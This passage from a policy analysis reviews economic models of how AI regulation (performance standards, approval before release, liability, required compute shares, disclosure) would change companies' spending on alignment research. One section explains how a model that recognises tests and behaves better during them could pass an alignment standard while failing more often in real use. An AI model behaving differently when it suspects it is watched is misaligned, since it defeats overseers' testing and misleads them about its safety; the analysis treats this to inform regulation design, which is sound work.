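*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different reason for underfunding. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost of the AI's mistakes, and both they and the developer can pay for more safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety training, but each negotiates alone. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, where the gap between private and public benefit is probably wider.

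Competition between developers has mixed effects on research into harm. Figueroa and colleagues model firms that race for a whole market and split a fixed budget between building a product and investigating whether it causes harm. Each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating lowers its chance of winning. The firms together can still investigate more than a monopolist would, especially if luck largely decides who wins.

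### Safety work that also makes models more powerful

The earlier model of a firm with two uses for its budget shows how a rule affects a firm whose safety research also improves its product. At the same price ratio of 0.5, a rule that raises the return on safety by a fifth increases the number of safety researchers from 20 to about 26 out of 100.

Now suppose that half of each unit of safety work also advances capability. The firm's capability work is then c + s/2, and moving a researcher to safety costs the firm only half a researcher's worth of capability work. The firm does best when

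s/(c + s/2) = 4(p_s/p_c)²

The table shows the effect of the same rule in each case. With overlap, the rows add up to more than 100 because each safety researcher also counts as half a capability researcher.

| | Safety researchers before the rule | After | Capability work before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Half overlap, price ratio still 0.5 | 67 | 84 | 67 | 58 |
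| Half overlap, price ratio low enough that the firm starts with 20 | 20 | 28 | 90 | 86 |

If safety research's own return stays at half that of capability research, overlap alone raises the number of safety researchers at the firm from 20 to 67, far more than the rule adds. This is the optimists' case. A real company that puts a small share of its research into safety must either see little overlap or earn very little from safety itself.

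The last row describes such a company. The rule adds 8 safety researchers instead of 6, and capability work falls by about 4 percent instead of 8, so overlap makes the rule less of a burden on the company. If the company can hire freely, it ends with about 29 people on safety and 76 on capability, and its total capability work does not change. In all three rows, the ratio of safety work to capability work rises by 44 percent. So for someone who worries mainly about capabilities running ahead of safety, the rule brings the same proportional improvement with or without overlap.

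A regulator would need a good measurement of how much safety research overlaps with capability research, and nobody has one. In the model of compute described below, Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and asks how much a regulator would add to the risk of catastrophe by fixing compute shares before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions without overlap, the fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest achievable risk in the main comparison. When a fifth of safety compute also advanced capability, the gap reached 5.9 points. The regulator could have eliminated that gap by first learning whether the two kinds of research overlapped, but learning whether safety research was weak or strong would not have reduced it.

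### Five kinds of rule and their closest cases

| Rule | Closest earlier case | What happened there | Main difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Exhaust and carbon dioxide limits for cars | Research on cleaner cars rose | No agreed measure of alignment |
| Approval before release | Cancer drugs | Companies developed what they could prove quickly | Companies use a model themselves before they release it |
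| Liability | Medical devices | Safety research probably rose, mostly at large firms | Damages could exceed anything a company can pay |
| Required share of compute | None | | Companies can relabel capability work |
| Disclosure | Publicity about CT scanner accidents | Hospitals wanted safer machines | Most buyers cannot judge alignment |

### A performance standard for alignment

An alignment standard like the car rules would set a required result, such as a maximum rate at which a model deceives its users, and let the company choose the method. If the car cases are a guide, alignment research would rise, and capability research would not have to fall if companies could hire more researchers. The standard would have to require more than companies already achieve.

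Engineers agree on how to measure carbon dioxide emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure alignment. Testers can count how often a model breaks its instructions, but they need many tests to rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar tasks. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion, they would need three billion tests.

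Models also sometimes suspect that they are in a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and follows the rule in those. Testers will find a failure rate of 0.4 in 1,000, and the model will pass a limit of 1 in 1,000. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but training could teach an AI model to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. A company that trained its model to do well on the official test could strengthen this tendency, and its spending would still look like alignment research.

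Officials may also target the wrong problem. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, published in 2021 and more than 100 pages long, did not mention large language models. Within two years, these models were the main subject of the debate. A numerical limit on alignment would go out of date faster than a limit on exhaust gases, because the chemistry of those gases does not change.

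### A weak standard in the wrong place

Often one developer builds a general AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard placed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, customers pay more for a safer product. The developer decides how much safety to build in, the specialist adds more, and the two share the revenue in a proportion they agreed on beforehand. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety they add. Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety and they split it equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, safety reaches 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

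Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and safety drops to 0.49. If the minimum is 0.4, the developer still does better by adding nothing, and safety falls by a fifth. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect.

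Laufer and colleagues prove that as long as both companies get some of the revenue, there is always a weak standard on the specialist that backfires. They also prove that minimum standards on both companies can leave everyone better off. In the example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. The companies could not get this result through a promise alone, because once the developer has added 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 needed to reach 1. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

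In Tsoy's model, minimum standards on the developer or on the firms using its AI never reduce total safety, and a standard below what the firms already achieve changes nothing. Tsoy says the result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because their model has simpler costs and does not represent competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too, because Tsoy's developer negotiates its fees after choosing how much to spend on safety, so it is paid less if it spends less. Real contracts between AI companies and their customers fall somewhere between the two models, since companies publish prices in advance but customers can switch to a rival's AI.

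Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly, and Tsoy adds that a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. The main lesson for alignment research is that the law needs to cover developers, who do most of this research. A law that covered only uses such as hiring or credit would give them little reason to do more of it. When Laufer and colleagues simulated products with both safety and performance, a rule on the specialist alone led the developer to work only on performance. When work on safety made work on performance cheaper, a developer that was itself regulated exceeded the required level of safety.

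### Approval before release

The cancer trials suggest that if an AI company needed approval to release a model, it would work on problems whose solutions it could demonstrate soon. A company can show within weeks that its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. Showing that the model stays trustworthy while running a year-long project takes at least a year, and by then the company will have replaced it. If a model leads the market for eight months, even a two-month review uses up a quarter of that time.

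Requiring approval would also lower the return on capability research, so the share of research devoted to safety could rise even if the amount of safety research did not.

A regulator of AI could accept an early sign of alignment, as the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints for blood cancers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, might provide such a sign if it could reliably reveal that a model was hiding something. As with surrogate endpoints, someone would first have to show that the sign predicts how models behave later, and the government might have to pay for that work.

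Approval rules can also narrow the range of technologies being developed, an effect that a count of drugs would not reveal. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor, according to Bryan and Teodoridis. By 1962 the American Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for proven designs, and safety rules came to favour the same ones. Light water reactors then took over the world market, although experts at the time did not think them the most promising type for either safety or efficiency. Gans instead attributes their success to the navy, which had already chosen them for submarines, and private companies followed. The regulator therefore probably reinforced an existing lead. Approval rules for AI could likewise favour established alignment methods by accepting only those that regulators already know.

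The comparison with drugs fails in two ways. A drug can't hurt patients until they take it, but an AI company uses a new model for its own programming and research before customers see it, so approval for sale would come after some of the danger has begun. Companies also keep changing their models after release, and a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review.

### Liability

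The medical device evidence suggests that liability would increase safety research at large companies, on dangers they already know about. The leading AI companies are large, and they already know about faulty advice and other everyday failures from complaints and lawsuits.

Gans's model supports liability over restrictions imposed in advance. In the model, two technologies compete, and the regulator can tax or ban one only once there is evidence that it is harmful. Liability then does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst because people keep using the harmful version that already exists. Liability can beat the tax because the tax covers only the technology with proven harm, while liability also makes firms consider the possible harm from the untested one.

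The ranking holds even if firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause, but only for the moderate harms that Gans assumes. Gans expects bans to become more attractive if harms are much larger.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion thinks its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and that $2 billion of alignment research would halve that chance. The research would save society $5 billion in expected damage. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected saving is $250 million, which is less than the research costs, and it has no financial reason to do the research. Even a rich AI company is judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages) in a catastrophe this large, as small device makers were in much smaller accidents.

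Trout proposes compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check AI companies' work. Insurers sometimes inspect their customers, set safety conditions and pay for safety research. But insurance can also make customers more careless, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and encouraging the few leading developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. No insurer could pay $10 trillion either, so the benefit would have to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and research.

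It also matters whom the law holds responsible. An AI developer has much more influence over what its customers build than DuPont had over jaw implants, so holding the developer liable could do more good than it did in DuPont's case. In an extension of Tsoy's model, however, holding the developer liable gives similar results to holding only its customers liable, because the fees already pass part of the customers' costs on to the developer.

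### A required share of compute

A law could require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. None of the older cases involved such a rule. OpenAI broke its promise of 20 percent, but because the promise was voluntary, this is weak evidence about a legal requirement.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. With 5 percent of compute on safety, this period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule raises every company's safety share to 25 percent, the risk falls to about 54 percent. Five times as much compute makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of what companies learn about safety needs no dedicated compute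 and that the rest has diminishing returns. In this model, a common limit on how fast the companies develop AI lowers the risk much more, to about 4 percent, and stretches the period to 69 months.

These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the 5 percent safety share, which is somewhat above the roughly 4 percent of total compute that Anthropic's July estimate implies.

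In the earlier paper on compute, Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model starts with 50 percent of compute on capability research, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety. If the extra compute comes from customers, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, so customers wait longer for better service, but safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability.

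Gan limits customers' loss to about two months of service. If only customers give up compute, the safety share can rise from 5 to about 15 percent, which cuts the modelled risk from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the extra safety work early in the period cuts it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger.

Whether companies should take compute for safety research from capability research or from serving customers depends largely on how much compute already goes to capability research. Gan finds that if that share is above about 64 percent, the compute should come from capability research, however much more customers could use. Anthropic's share may well be above 64 percent, but its accounts don't settle whether it is. If companies started with 18 percent of their compute on safety instead of the assumed 5, the compute should also come from capability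 research in every case.

This shows what a regulator should aim for, but it does not predict what companies would do, because Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how they use their compute. Suppose a law requires 20 percent of research compute to go to safety and a company is at 6 percent. The company could move 14 percent of its research compute from capability to safety, or it could relabel as safety the same amount of compute it already spends on making models follow instructions better, without changing its research.

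The temptation to relabel other work as alignment research would be strong if Gan is right that Anthropic values using compute for research more than the money it could earn by selling that compute. A required share would probably still increase alignment research if it were far above what companies could reach by relabelling, and if officials defined alignment research before companies had a reason to argue about the definition.

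### Disclosure

Disclosure rules, the most common kind of AI rule so far, require companies to publish information about their safety work, tests or accidents. Their effect depends on who reads the information. Publicity about the CT scanner accidents reached hospitals, which are expert buyers. Most chatbot users can't compare how well two companies have aligned their models, and some of the harm from poor alignment would fall on people who never bought either product.

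A duty to publish can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, whatever the firm learns about harm becomes public, and the regulator can fine the firm only for proven harm. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves an unexamined product on the market, so investigating can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, but the firm still gains nothing by investigating, because proof of harm brings a fine that takes the whole profit.

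The model suits products that a firm cannot easily change, such as asbestos. An AI company can often retrain its system after finding a fault, so it has a reason to look for faults that is missing from the model. The result still favours requiring companies to run tests and publish the findings over requiring them to publish only what they already know.

Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits of safety controls, will not slow the race between AI companies, because a company would still gain as much by getting ahead. Publishing how much compute companies spend on safety would not change that either. In Gan's model, the companies would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. But in practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they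 published.

### Researchers or compliance staff

Any of these rules could lead companies to hire report writers instead of researchers, and AI companies will mostly respond to documentation requirements by producing documents. The clearest precedent is the GDPR, which expanded the market for compliance software more than the market for tools that keep data hidden.

A rise in safety staff can hide a fall in alignment research. Suppose a company with 20 alignment researchers hires four people to write safety documents and moves five of the researchers to tests that a law requires. Its safety staff has grown from 20 to 24, but only 15 people now do alignment research.

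Money is unlikely to be the main constraint at the largest companies. A compliance department of 200 people at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The scarcer resource is the time of people who understand the models well enough to test them, and many of those people now do alignment research.

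Testing is still useful for alignment. AI researchers can learn from tests what to fix, as device makers did from accident reports, but before anyone gets hurt. There are not yet good tests that everyone trusts for deception, or for whether models behave differently when people are watching, so a company that has to run such tests must first do research. Of the duties in current laws, the duty to test is therefore the most likely to increase alignment research, provided that regulators reject tests that a model can pass by recognising that it is being tested.
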